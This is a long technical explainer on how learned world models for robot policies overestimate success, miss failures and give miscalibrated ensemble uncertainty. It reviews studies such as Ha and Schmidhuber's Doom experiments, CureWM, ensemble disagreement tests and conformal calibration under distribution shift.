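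In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber found that their world model predicted success for actions that failed in the real game. Their agent played a scene from the video game Doom in which monsters shoot fireballs from across a room, and its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 trials of an agent acting at random and used them to train a world model to predict the next compressed image and whether the agent would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside the model.

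In early experiments, the controller discovered a way of moving that kept the monsters in the model from firing, or made fireballs disappear as they formed. This doesn't work in the real game. Such tricks were easier to find because the controller also received the model's internal memory as an input. The conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), explains that a policy like this usually fails in reality because it visits states unlike those in the training data.

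Ha and Schmidhuber then varied the model's temperature, which controls how random its predictions are. They trained a controller at each setting and ran it 100 times in the real game. The number after each ± measures how much the scores varied.

| Temperature | Score in the world model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
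| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |

An evaluator who saw only the model's scores would have picked the controller trained at a temperature of 0.10, because it had the highest average and the smallest spread. In the real game, it did slightly worse than random play. At that temperature, the monsters in the model never fire, whatever the agent does, so the controller needed no trick to score well. The model represents the next state as a mixture of several bell curves, and with so little randomness it never switches to the one in which a fireball appears.

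Once the model produced fireballs, the spread of its scores became more informative. Between temperatures 1.15 and 1.30, the spread fell by about half in the model and by three quarters in the real game. This is weak evidence, though, because the controller changed along with the temperature.

Robot policies trained in today's video models have the same weakness. *WoVR* (2026) describes long rollouts in which accumulated errors end in a false success, which the training then rewards. Its method starts rollouts close to the decisive moments of contact, so that fewer errors build up beforehand. In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to estimate how unreliable each generated clip is, and cut the reward for unreliable clips. On a simulated benchmark, their policies succeeded in 63.7% of trials, compared with 60.9% for a simplified version of WoVR's method, 56.8%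 for another method that trains in a world model, and 48.7% for the original policy.

All three methods improved the policy, so training in a flawed model can still be worthwhile. But these success rates come from the benchmark's simulator, not from the world model in which the policies trained. A company that trains its warehouse policy in a world model should also test it outside that model, since its score there is likely to be too high.

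### How optimistic are current models?

Yang and colleagues measure optimism by altering a successful action sequence so that it should fail. The gripper squeezes too weakly, lets go too early, loses its hold while carrying, shakes during contact, tilts, or overshoots the object. The first image stays the same. Models that take written instructions receive a description of the mistake instead of altered actions. A vision-language model judges the generated videos, and the failure-preservation score is the percentage that show the failure. Optimism is 100% minus this score.

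Across 12 model configurations, the share of failures preserved ranged from 12.8% to 87.2%. DreamDojo, a robot world model with 2 billion parameters, preserved 48.7%. Further training on successful demonstrations by a humanoid robot raised the share of ordinary tasks it completed from 14% to 92% but lowered the share of failures it preserved to 23.1%. The 14-billion-parameter version kept objects more consistent than the smaller one but preserved only 12.8% of failures, even without the further training. A company that picks its world model by how well it reproduces normal trials could therefore end up with one that misses more failures.

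The general video generator Wan 2.1 has the highest score, 87.2%, but it completed only 58% of tasks when the instructions were correct. A model that often fails to show success will also predict many failures correctly by accident.

Yang and colleagues also assumed the altered actions would fail and did not run them. When Xu and colleagues made the same six kinds of change in a simulator, 1,196 of 1,680 altered sequences still succeeded. Many of those changes were mild, but 16 of 56 trials succeeded even with the strongest version of letting go too early. Some of the predictions that *MiraBench* counts as optimistic may therefore be correct, depending on how large its changes were.

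### Failures of the wrong kind, and missing cliffs

A model can also predict about the right number of failures but get their causes wrong. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang and colleagues sorted failures into planning errors, such as reaching for the wrong object, and execution errors, such as dropping the right one. They compared seven world models with a conventional simulator of two-armed robots. On average, the models' estimates of how often each type occurred were off by 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points. Two runs of the simulator differed by only 6.1 points.

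The models also predicted failures at the wrong stage of the task. When one policy had to arrange blocks by size, in 66% of reference trials it failed while grasping the small block, and in 16% it failed while placing it. In DreamDojo, those figures were 6% and 46%. Based on such predictions, the warehouse company might redesign how its robot sets boxes down when the problem is how it picks them up.

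The world models also usually underestimated the effect of small changes in the scene, which is more serious for a risk estimate. Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs of conditions that differed slightly in an object's position, angle or size, but whose success rates under the same policy differed by at least 30 points in the simulator. They fixed a set of 60 such pairs and measured the success rates again with new random seeds. Each world model then ran the same policy ten times in each condition. In 400 of 420 comparisons (95.2%), the world model predicted a smaller change in success rate than the one measured in the simulator.

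In one case, a policy that adjusts a bottle succeeded every time in the simulator with the bottle at −60° and never at −80°. Four world models predicted a higher success rate at −80°, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points. If both angles are equally common, the variance of the success rate between scenes is 0.25 in the simulator but only 0.01 in a model that predicts a 20-point drop. An evaluator who used the spread between scenes to find the robot's weak points would probably miss this failure.

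The 95.2% figure is biased upward because the pairs were chosen for their large changes. Even a model whose errors were purely random would understate most of these changes. The test also doesn't measure how often the models predict a sharp change where none exists. But even the best of the seven models predicted a change in the wrong direction, or no change, in about a quarter of comparisons for size, a third for position and two fifths for angle. A second run of the simulator agreed with the first at least 95% of the time.

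### Training on actions that really failed

Xu and colleagues tried to fix existing models by showing them what different actions do in the same situation. Their method, CureWM, starts from a successful demonstration and finds the moments when the robot approaches, grasps, carries and places the object. It keeps the actions before a chosen moment, then applies one of the six changes from *MiraBench* at several strengths. The altered sequence runs in a simulator or on a real robot, and counts as a failure or not based only on its outcome.

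This produced 242 failures and 580 successes from 27 demonstrations in the simulated LIBERO-Goal tasks. The researchers added them to the original training data of Cosmos Policy without changing its architecture or training objective. Cosmos Policy predicts future images and a value that estimates how well an action will turn out. Optimism here is the share of failing sequences with a value above 0.5, and a false alarm is a successful sequence with a value of 0.5 or less.

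They also report AUROC, which measures how well the values separate success from failure. It is the probability that a randomly chosen successful sequence has a higher value than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counted as half. Random guessing scores 0.5, and perfect ranking scores 1. AUROC doesn't depend on where the evaluator sets the threshold.

The test used 484 failing and 1,196 successful sequences that were not in the added data. The comparison model received the same amount of extra training on the original data alone.

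| | Without CureWM | With CureWM |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism | 79.6% | 30.2% |
| False alarms | 31.0% | 38.0% |
| Mean value, failing actions | 0.602 | 0.300 |
| Mean value, successful actions | 0.605 | 0.582 |
| AUROC | 0.495 | 0.743 |

Without the repair, the values were no better than guesses. With it, the value of failing actions fell by half, while that of successful ones barely changed. However, the table shows the best of four training runs, across which optimism ranged from 30.2% to 43.0%, with a mean of 38%. The model got much better at detecting weak grips and early releases, but no better at detecting shaking during contact, and false alarms for tilted grippers rose from 35% to 68%.

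Xu and colleagues then tested whether ordinary failures would have worked as well as constructed ones. They ran the original policy 8,000 times, collected 238 failures, and trained one model on 140 of them and another on 140 constructed failures, with everything else matched as closely as possible. The mean values of successful and failing actions differed by 0.124 in the model trained on constructed failures, compared with 0.014 in the model trained on the policy's own. That fits the argument about seeing several actions in one situation. But the test set contained the same six kinds of constructed failure, which favours the model that trained on them. The comparison also didn't test the failures a company's own policy will produce, which are the ones the company cares about most.

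The method also worked on a real robot arm that picks up a cup and puts it down. The model generates video, so the researchers checked whether its predicted images were closer to the recorded success or to the recorded failure. Of 30 failing sequences, 27 were predicted to look more like the success after training on successful demonstrations alone, and 10 were after CureWM. Human raters who didn't know which model had produced the videos saw fewer false successes. On the first 15 sequences, they saw 8 in the videos made before the final round of training and none in the repaired model's videos.

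### When low optimism means nothing

On another set of tasks, LIBERO-10, the repaired model had an optimism of only 2.5%, but its false-alarm rate was 99.4% and its AUROC was 0.493. It gave low values to nearly all the failures, but also to nearly all the successes, so it could not tell them apart. The unrepaired model did the same, possibly because the training targets shrink by 1% for each step left, so a certain success more than 69 steps away gets a target below 0.5.

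Training on wrong labels can produce a similar result. When Xu and colleagues labelled all 822 altered sequences as failures, including the 580 that had succeeded, optimism on the training failures fell to 10.3%, lower than with the correct labels. But the mean value of successful actions also fell, to 0.147, and optimism on new failures was 57.9%, almost twice that of the model trained with the correct labels.

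For a policy that usually succeeds, false alarms can distort the failure rate more than optimism does. With c for the false-alarm rate,

f_sim = f(1 − b) + (1 − f)c

If the LIBERO-Goal error rates applied to a robot that fails 4% of the time, the unrepaired model would estimate its failure rate at about 31% and the repaired model at about 39%. The repaired model's raw estimate is further from the true rate even though it is much better at distinguishing good actions from bad ones. A different threshold might correct the estimate, but the company would need trials with known outcomes to choose it.

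### Other repairs

*DreamTrue* avoids running the failing actions. It changes where the robot's hand ends up and has the world model generate a video of the result. Some errors in these videos are visible without a real recording for comparison, such as an object that rises after the gripper has missed it. People labelled such defects in thousands of videos, a second model learned to spot them, and its scores guided further training of the world model. In 160 test scenes with altered actions, human judges found faulty interactions in 6.3% of videos, down from 48.1%. The model's estimates of the success rate were off by about 7 points on average, compared with 12.9 for a baseline that often showed failed grasps as completed tasks.

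The defect detector was right about interactions in only 83% of test clips, and it can miss errors that the cameras don't show clearly. It also checks whether a video looks possible, not whether it matches what would really happen. If a box would slip in reality but the video shows a firm grip, the detector has no visible defect to find.

Another option is to train the world model on more varied recordings. *PlayWorld* (2026) uses recordings of robots playing with objects on their own instead of demonstrations, and its predicted success rates correlated with real ones at 0.88. *GroundedDream* combines demonstrations with successful and failed policy trials, and adds a training signal that compares whole generated trials with recorded ones under the same actions. This raised its AUROC from 0.712 to 0.849. On a real robot, training in the improved model raised the original policy's success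 rate by 20 percentage points, compared with 8 for training in the unimproved model.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ProWorld*, made their failures in a physics simulator. They replayed successful trials with the gripper shifted to one side and kept those in which the object hardly rose. These missed grasps made up 10% of the data in the final adaptation to the real robot. Across three policies and four real tasks, the correlation between generated and real success rates rose only from 0.93 to 0.95, but the fitted line changed more. With x for the real success rate and y for the generated one, in percent, it went from

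y = 0.76x + 18.41 to y = 0.82x + 10.53

With the failure data, a policy that never succeeds would appear to succeed about 11% of the time instead of 18%, so most of the optimism about bad policies remains. The line gives about 89% for a policy with a real success rate of 96%, slightly further from the truth than the 91% it gave without the failure data. The company's robot would seem to fail almost three times as often as it does.

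## Does disagreement between models show where they are wrong?

If five models predict five different landing places for the same box, at least four of them are wrong. Disagreement can reveal some errors before a real trial. But five models can agree on the wrong place, so an evaluator has to check how closely disagreement corresponds to error on recordings with known outcomes. It makes sense to start with recordings from conditions like those of training, because a changed environment, such as a slippery floor, is a harder test.

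### Ranking and scale

The spread between models has the right ranking if predictions with a larger spread also have larger errors, and the right scale if it is about as large as the errors. Suppose the company's five models predict where four boxes will land. For each box, the forecast is the average of the five predictions, and the spread is their standard deviation.

| Box | Spread | Error of the forecast |
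|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 mm | 10 mm |
| 2 | 2 mm | 20 mm |
| 3 | 3 mm | 30 mm |
| 4 | 4 mm | 40 mm |

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, measures the ranking. It replaces each value by its position in the order from smallest to largest. With n predictions, no ties, and d for the difference between the two positions of each prediction,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here every d is 0, so ρ is 1. If the errors of boxes 3 and 4 changed places, ρ would be 0.8.

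Coverage measures whether the spread has the right scale. It is the share of errors no larger than the spread (one-sigma coverage) or twice the spread (two-sigma coverage). If the errors are normally distributed and the spread is right, these shares are about 68% and 95%. In the table, both are zero. The error-to-spread ratio, the average size of the error divided by the average spread, should be about 0.80, because a normal variable lies on average √(2/π) standard deviations from its mean. In the table, it is 10.

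The spread can also have the right scale without identifying the worst forecasts. If the errors have a standard deviation of 25 mm and the models' spread is always 25 mm, the coverage is right, but the spread is the same for good and bad forecasts. An evaluator who only wants to know which rollouts to check first needs the right ranking, while reporting a failure rate of "4%, plus or minus 5 points" requires the right scale.

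### Which statistic tracks error best?

By 2022, researchers who trained policies inside learned models were using several statistics to detect model error but had rarely compared them. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2022) compared six of these statistics with the squared error in the predicted next state on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper.

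One test used recordings of policies that had not produced the training data. The other was closer to a policy exploiting a model. Lu and colleagues trained policies inside the models with no penalty for uncertainty and chose the five whose returns the models overestimated most. They then replayed the steps the models had generated in the original simulator. The table shows the rank correlations.

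| Statistic | HalfCheetah, other policies | Hopper, other policies | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Largest difference between two members | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Largest noise level any member predicts | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
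| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one member from the rest | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The ensemble variance in the table is the total from the law of total variance, so it includes the noise that each member predicts. The predicted noise alone works fairly well even though the simulator's dynamics are deterministic, probably because a network learns its noise level from the size of its own mistakes. The last two statistics did badly. Lu and colleagues suggest that they depend too heavily on the exact shape of each member's bell curve.

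For HalfCheetah, even the best statistics became less reliable once the policies exploited the model, which is when an evaluator most needs a warning. The correlations also don't show whether the spreads are the right size, since multiplying every spread by ten would leave them unchanged.

### A walking robot with the right ranking and the wrong scale

Singh tested both properties in November 2026 on the four-legged robot's model, which Li, Krause and Hutter released as the Robotic World Model. Its follow-up, RWM-U, lowers the reward where the model seems unreliable, based on disagreement between five predictors. Singh rebuilt the model from its published description and also tested the released version on ten 20-second recordings, which give 20 non-overlapping stretches of 400 steps.

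Disagreement ranked the errors very well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over the first 100 steps, the length of the rollouts in which RWM-U trains policies. Some of this correlation could arise because disagreement and error both tend to grow during a rollout. But from 8 steps on, disagreement ranked the errors better than the step number alone did.

The spread was far too small. At 100 steps, one-sigma coverage was 4.6% instead of 68%, and the spread would have needed to be 31 times as large to reach 68%. Even after a single step from the true state, before any errors had accumulated, coverage was only 16% and the spread needed to be 6.6 times as large. At 368 steps, it needed to be 42 times as large.

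### Why the spread was too small

Each of the five predictors shares 89% of its parameters with the other four, so a mistake in the shared trunk affects all five and creates no disagreement. When Singh trained fully separate models instead, the error-to-spread ratio at 100 steps improved by a factor of 1.8 and coverage rose by 6 points. Some of this gain may come from the separate models having more parameters in total.

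The released code also feeds the average of the five predictions back to all five predictors at every step. In the earlier conveyor example, five models add drifts of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 mm per step. If each model continues from its own predictions, their positions after 100 steps have a standard deviation of about 141 mm. If all five restart from the average position at every step, the standard deviation stays at about 1.4 mm. If the real box drifts by 1 mm per step, the average prediction is about 100 mm off after 100 steps.

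Singh changed the code so that each predictor continued from its own outputs. Coverage at 100 steps then rose from 4.6% to 33%, which is still about half of what it should be.

The loss function causes a separate fault in the figure that is meant to measure the variability of the world. Each predictor outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. During training, the code draws a sample μ + σz, where z is a standard normal number, and penalises its squared distance from the recorded value y. The average penalty is

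E[(μ + σz − y)²] = (μ − y)² + σ²

This loss is smallest when σ is 0, whatever the value of μ, so training pushes every predictor towards predicting no noise. The PETS loss doesn't have this problem because it divides the squared error by σ², so the loss becomes very large when σ is too small.

In the released model, σ was 1,827 times smaller than the error after one step. The developers had interpreted its low value as a sign that the environment has little randomness. Singh found that on artificial data with known noise, training with this loss made σ 22 times too small, while a PETS-style loss made it about right. RWM-U doesn't use σ in its reward penalty, so this fault doesn't explain the small disagreement. But an evaluator who used σ to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty would conclude that almost none of the uncertainty was aleatoric.

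### Correcting the scale afterwards

Multiplying every spread by the same number can't correct the scale, because the factor needed grows from 6.6 to 42 during a rollout. Singh therefore fitted a separate factor for each rollout length on nine of the recordings and tested the factors on the tenth. One-sigma coverage was then within 10 percentage points of 68% at every length tested.

Two-sigma coverage at 100 steps was still only 84%. The errors had heavier tails than a normal distribution, so errors of more than two standard deviations were about three times as common as they should have been (16% instead of 5%). This matters a great deal for a risk estimate, which depends mainly on rare, large errors.

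The correction was also less reliable on recordings that the rebuilt models had never seen. Pooled coverage at 100 steps was 67%, but coverage was acceptable in only 72 of 180 individual checks. All these results come from one robot walking on flat ground, and the released model may have been trained on the same ten recordings.

### Rollouts that return to familiar states

The walking robot's model predicts sensor readings directly. Models that predict a latent state can fail differently, as *Biased Dreams* found in four simulated control tasks with five training runs each. Its models had the two-part latent state described earlier. The researchers trained five additional predictors to measure disagreement, and a decoder to estimate the robot's body position from the latent state. They then ran the actions from each 50-step rollout in the simulator and compared the resulting positions with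 the decoded ones.

Disagreement stayed low in rollouts that started from a state with low disagreement, and quickly fell to the same low level in rollouts that started from a state with high disagreement. The position error grew in both cases. The predicted rewards were also too high.

The paper attributes this to latent rollouts drifting towards states that are common in the training data, where the predictors agree. In the warehouse, a rollout might start with a box wedged at an odd angle and, within a few steps, turn into an ordinary scene with the box upright. The predictors could then all agree on what happens to an upright box, although the real one is still wedged. A trained policy may also do well in these familiar states, which would explain the inflated rewards.

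The evidence for the drift is weaker than the evidence for the gap between disagreement and error. It comes from two-dimensional plots of the latent states, and the researchers present the drift as an observation that needs more study. For comparison, they plotted an ensemble that predicts a similar robot's state directly. From an unfamiliar start, its predictions became unstable and its disagreement stayed high, which would at least have warned an evaluator.

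Khan and Šiljak did not find the same drift in their frozen-feature model of the block-pushing task. Disagreement kept growing over 50 steps but became worse at ranking errors. Its rank correlation with the error in the block's position fell from 0.56 after one step to 0.22 by step 15.

These figures were calculated separately at each step. Pooling all the steps gave a higher correlation, but a simple step counter then ranked the errors equally well. The pooled correlation is mostly due to late predictions being worse than early ones, which an evaluator knows without an ensemble. Movement explained some of the correlation within each step, because disagreement was larger when the block moved further. Comparing only cases with similar movement lowered the one-step correlation from 0.56 to 0.41. The ensemble had only three predictors, all trained far less than the original model.

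### How the result depends on the actions

Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested five separately trained predictors of a simulated running robot, all using frozen image features. The rank correlation between their disagreement and their error was 0.678 with actions from a policy trained for the task and 0.027 with random actions, where the 95% interval included zero. Further tests changed the starting situation and the later actions separately, and disagreement ranked errors less accurately as either moved away from what the policy normally does.

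This is a problem for policy evaluation even if the warehouse stays the same, because the company's new policy may choose actions that are rare in the recordings. A ranking that is good for the old policy's actions may not hold for the new policy's. The company should therefore test disagreement on some trials of the new policy.

The results also differed between types of model. In later tests on the same robot, the rank correlation was 0.776 for one family of latent models and 0.417 for another. Vakalis tried to improve the ranking by adding a measure of how far each prediction was from the training data. This improved the ranking slightly for the frozen-feature predictors, on which Vakalis had developed the combined score, but made it slightly worse for the other two families.

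How well disagreement reveals error also depends on how error is measured. The frozen-feature test used the distance between image features, which can be small even when the model is seriously wrong about the task. In three models from another family, Vakalis changed the robot's motor commands and compared the predicted effects with the real ones. The predicted change in the features pointed in nearly the right direction overall (a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect). But the part of the change that shows the robot's speed pointed in an almost unrelated direction and was about twice as large as it should have been. For speed, the models' predictions were worse than assuming that the new commands had no effect. Khan and Šiljak likewise found that disagreement ranked errors in the latent state much better than errors in the block's real position.

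### Different seeds of one video model

A company with only one video model can still run it several times with different random seeds. In the diffusion models that Seo and colleagues steered, the seed sets the initial noise. Disagreement between seeds is the within-model part of the variance. It may come from a lack of data, or from randomness that the model has learned correctly.

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* tests this kind of disagreement on a video model with 350 million parameters, trained on 200 simulated tasks. The researchers fixed the past frames and the action, generated the next latent state with several seeds, and measured the variance. They divided this variance by the usual amount of movement in the scene, because fast scenes produce more variance whether or not the model is wrong. On about 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, more disagreement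 went with worse generated video, with a rank correlation of about −0.80 between this measure and video quality.

This is good evidence that seed disagreement can rank predictions, but movement may explain much of the result. Each video's score was its improvement over repeating the last real frame, which is hard to beat when a scene barely moves. The disagreement measure divides variance by movement, so little movement also makes it larger. The two measures can therefore be related even if disagreement between seeds is unrelated to the model's errors. For detecting rollouts that were no better than a repeated frame, seed disagreement had an AUROC of 0.934, but movement alone had 0.927. Disagreement had a clearer advantage in finding tasks where the model ignored the actions, with 0.873 compared with 0.803.

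A correlation between spread and error also doesn't prove that the model is wrong where the spread is large. Suppose a perfect model generates one outcome X, and the real trial gives an independent outcome Y from the same distribution, with variance σ². Then

E[(X − Y)²] = 2σ²

The expected squared error is larger where the world is more random, even if the model is correct. Distinguishing model error from chance requires repeated trials from the same starting point, as with the paired robot trials discussed earlier.

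The seed spread also depends on how the evaluator runs the model. In *Fewer Steps, Better Plans*, Chen, Ovsjanikov and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict what a moving robot will see by turning noise into a prediction over a number of steps the user chooses. With the same trained weights, using fewer steps made predictions from different seeds more alike, and using a single step made them collapse towards their average.

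Less variation helped with planning. The robot's planner scored 120 possible paths, each with one random rollout, and averaged the best three. When the scores were very noisy, the best three were often paths that had scored well by chance. Cutting the steps from 49 to 4 reduced the average path error on one outdoor dataset from 1.36 to 1.30 units (about 25 cm each), though the generated images became less realistic. An evaluator could therefore reduce the seed spread just by changing a setting meant to save time, even though the model had learned nothing more about the world.

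In *Round-Trip Consistency*, Scheinker (2026) argues that any spread of samples measures how consistent a model's predictions are with each other, not whether they are correct. Scheinker trained one diffusion model to run both forwards and backwards in time. After a forward rollout of i steps, the model runs i steps back, and the distance between the state it returns to and the original starting state estimates the forward error. This takes only one extra rollout.

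On simulations of magnetised fluids, the distance ranked errors with a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 among rollouts of the same length. After calibration on the training rollouts, it predicted the size of the error to within a factor of 1.14 in 68% of cases. But forward and backward errors can cancel, so returning to the start doesn't guarantee a correct prediction. None of the three kinds of system studied included a policy choosing actions, so it isn't clear how well the method would work for the warehouse robot.

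### What to check before using a spread as an error bar

The failure rates from the warehouse company's five models had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. Before using this spread as an error bar, the company should test it against errors in predicted failure rates, because the studies above mostly compare disagreement with errors in predicted states, features or images. Singh wanted to compare disagreement with the error in predicted return, but the released data lacked the commands needed to compute the reward.

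The company could take 20 tasks with measured real failure rates and calculate the average and spread of the models' predictions for each. If the spread has the right scale and the errors are roughly normal, the real rate should lie within one standard deviation of the average in about 14 tasks and within two in about 19. The measured rates are also uncertain. With 40 real trials and a true failure rate of 4%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so if the models' spread is 5 points, the comparison should use √(5² + 3²), or about 6 points.

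This test should use the same policy, rollout length and sampler settings as the evaluation. Each model should continue from its own predictions. Someone should also read the training code to check that the loss doesn't reward a variance of zero. The company would have to repeat the test after retraining the models, since a correction fitted to one set of models may not work for the next.

A comparison of two methods also needs enough independent trials. An error at one step of a walking trial affects the steps that follow, so the trial's 400 steps are not 400 independent tests. With only four independent trials, the differences between the methods have 16 possible sign patterns, so a two-sided sign test can't give a p-value below 2/16, or 1/8, even if one method does better in all four.

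If the ranking is accurate but the coverage isn't, the company can still use the spread to choose which rollouts to watch and which boxes to try first on the real robot. But if the ranking is no better than simpler guides, such as the step number or the amount of movement in the scene, the company could save the cost of training five models.

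## What happens to the spread when the world has changed?

Suppose the company has tested its five models on recent recordings, and the spread between them had about the right ranking and scale, but then something changes before the robot starts work. The company might switch to a faster policy, which swings boxes in ways the recordings hardly show. It might install new lamps that change the camera images. Or a supplier might start using smoother cardboard, which looks the same but slips out of the gripper more easily.

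A world model learns which outcomes y tend to follow an input x, which consists of recent images and the next actions. The faster policy and the new lamps cause covariate shift, a change in how often each input occurs, p(x). The smoother cardboard causes concept shift, a change in what follows the same input, p(y|x). Concept shift is harder to detect from a model's predictions because the model computes them from x alone.

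### A new policy in the same warehouse

The physics that the model learned still holds under a new policy, but the model's error bars can become wrong. In conformal prediction, one way to set error bars, the evaluator runs the model on recordings with known outcomes and uses the 90th percentile of its errors as the margin. About 90% of new errors then fall within that margin, provided the new cases resemble the recorded ones.

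Suppose the model is off by less than 10 mm on every slow movement and by more than 10 mm on every fast one, and 90% of the recorded movements are slow. The margin is then 10 mm. If the new policy moves fast half the time, the margin covers only half of the errors.

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, correct this with importance weights, like those used earlier for rare failures. A recorded state s and action a get the weight

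w(s, a) = [d_new(s) / d_old(s)] · [π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)]

where d is how often a policy reaches the state and π is how often it then chooses the action. In the example, each fast movement gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5, and each slow one gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The weighted 90th percentile then falls among the errors of the fast movements, which gives a wider margin.

They tested this on 192 one-step predictions from recordings of a real robot arm, changing the mix to favour large movements. Under the strongest change, the ordinary 90% margin covered 55.0% of errors and the weighted one covered 90.9%. The weights came from a classifier trained to distinguish old cases from new ones. The classifier needs the new policy's states and actions but not their outcomes, so the company could use this method before deployment.

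However, Mittal and Gupta created the change by resampling the same 192 predictions, so every new case had a counterpart in the recordings. If the faster policy does something the recordings never show, no weight can make up for the missing data. The company also doesn't know which states the policy will reach in reality. It could take them from simulated rollouts, but those contain the model's errors.

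Disagreement between models is a weak guide to this kind of change. Vakalis found that it no longer ranked predictions by their error when the actions were random. In the same test, all five predictors produced futures that were closer together than the real ones. In Khan and Šiljak's block-pushing model, unfamiliar actions multiplied the error in the block's position by 2.6 by the tenth step, but multiplied disagreement by only 1.2.

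### A slippery floor

Khan and Šiljak also tested the same three predictors under changed physics. The predictors output image features instead of positions, so the researchers trained a small network, called a probe, to convert the features into the block's position. On new images, the probe was off by 2.7 pixels for a block 120 pixels wide.

The researchers ran 200 pairs of simulated rollouts for each condition. Both rollouts in a pair had the same starting state and actions, but the researchers changed something midway through one of them. At every step, the predictors received the last three real frames and predicted one step ahead. This was the most favorable setting for disagreement, since its rank correlation falls from 0.56 one step ahead to between 0.1 and 0.2 by step 50 of a rollout without new images. The table shows how much each change multiplied the error and the disagreement.

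| Change | Error in the block's position | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor, on which the block keeps sliding | × 2.79 | × 0.77 |
| More friction between the pusher and the block | × 1.45 | × 1.07 |
| Sudden shove of 80 pixels | × 11.2 | × 1.00 |
| Different lighting | no physical change | × 1.13 |

On the slippery floor, the error nearly tripled while disagreement fell by almost a quarter. The harmless change in lighting raised disagreement more than either change in friction did. Disagreement could not reflect the shove at first because no frame showed it yet. Two steps later, when the displaced block was in view, disagreement was 0.74 times its normal level.

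An alarm set to go off in 5% of unchanged rollouts would have gone off in 2% of those with the slippery floor and 3% of those with the shove. In the warehouse, such an alarm might stop the robot because of the new lamps but let it keep working with the slippery boxes.

Measurement error doesn't explain the result. The probe was less accurate in these tests, with a typical error of 4.8 pixels, but correcting for this raised the slippery-floor ratio from 2.79 to 3.04. The block's movement doesn't explain the result either. The block moved almost twice as far per step on the slippery floor, and disagreement usually rises with movement. When the researchers compared only steps with similar movement, disagreement fell even more.

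### Why the predictors kept agreeing

One possible explanation is that the image encoder had discarded the evidence of the change. To check this, Khan and Šiljak trained a classifier to recognise the slippery floor from the encoder's features for three successive frames. Its AUROC was 0.77, where 0.5 is chance, so the features did contain some evidence. For increased friction, the AUROC was only 0.60, which suggests that the encoder had lost much of the evidence of that change.

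They then replaced the two earlier frames in the predictors' input with copies of the current one, which removed all signs of movement. This took away a lot of information, since the block typically moved 46 pixels over those three frames on the slippery floor. But the prediction error changed by less than 3%, and disagreement rose by only about 5%. When they instead inserted earlier frames from a different rollout, the error rose by between 6% and 65%, and disagreement by between 24% and 28%. The predictors therefore used what the earlier frames showed, but almost none of the information about how the block had moved between them.

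Using that movement would have done little to improve the predictors' fit to the training data. On the normal floor, the block moves only while the robot pushes it, so the current frame and the action are nearly enough to predict the next frame. Friction was also the same in all the recordings, so a predictor could fit them well without learning to recognise a slippery floor from a block that keeps sliding.

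For this reason, the researchers don't expect a more diverse ensemble to help. Predictors with different starting weights or training samples might make different predictions about unfamiliar images. But if none of those predictions depends on how the block moves, none will change when the block starts to slide. The researchers suggest training on varied friction, or using predictors that infer the physics from recent movement, as some walking robots already do.

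Short training probably isn't why the predictors ignored the block's movement, because the fully trained original model ignored it too. The tests did not include a more diverse ensemble, and one with a predictor that did use the movement might behave differently. All the tests also used the same simulated task.

### Before deployment, the rollouts stay the same

In these tests, the predictors at least received images of the changed world. A rollout before deployment starts from a photograph, and everything after that comes from the policy and the model. Let x₀ be the starting image and c a property that the image doesn't show, such as how slippery the cardboard is. For a fixed model and policy,

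P(rollout | x₀, c) = P(rollout | x₀)

If the new boxes look like the old ones, the company will still get about 40 failures in 1,000 rollouts, even if the real robot now drops half its boxes. The variance, the CVaR and the disagreement between models will stay the same too.

Training on varied conditions only partly solves this. Suppose 4% of the recorded boxes were slippery, and the robot drops 2% of ordinary boxes and 50% of slippery ones. A model that had learned this perfectly would predict a failure rate of

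0.96 × 2% + 0.04 × 50% = 3.9%

Some rollouts would show boxes slipping, which could alert the company. But if all the new boxes are slippery, the real failure rate is 50%, and the rollout estimate will still be about 4%.

The company could get a better estimate by specifying the change in the model's input, if the model has an input for friction or accepts a written description. It could then run the policy at several levels of friction and see at which level the policy starts to fail. This works only if the model has learned the effects of friction and someone suspects that friction might change.

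### Models that predict their own accuracy

Some methods estimate how reliable a generated video is without waiting for the real outcome, so they can be used before deployment. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents one such method, C3, which attaches a small network to a video model. For each small patch of the video, the network outputs a probability q that the generated patch is within a chosen distance of the real one, measured in the model's compressed code.

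One version of C3 trains this network with the penalty (q − y)², where y is 1 if the patch was accurate and 0 if it wasn't. If such patches are accurate with probability p, the average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

This is smallest when q equals p, so the network does best by giving the true probability. That holds only for data like the training data, which is why Mei and colleagues limit their theoretical guarantee to such data.

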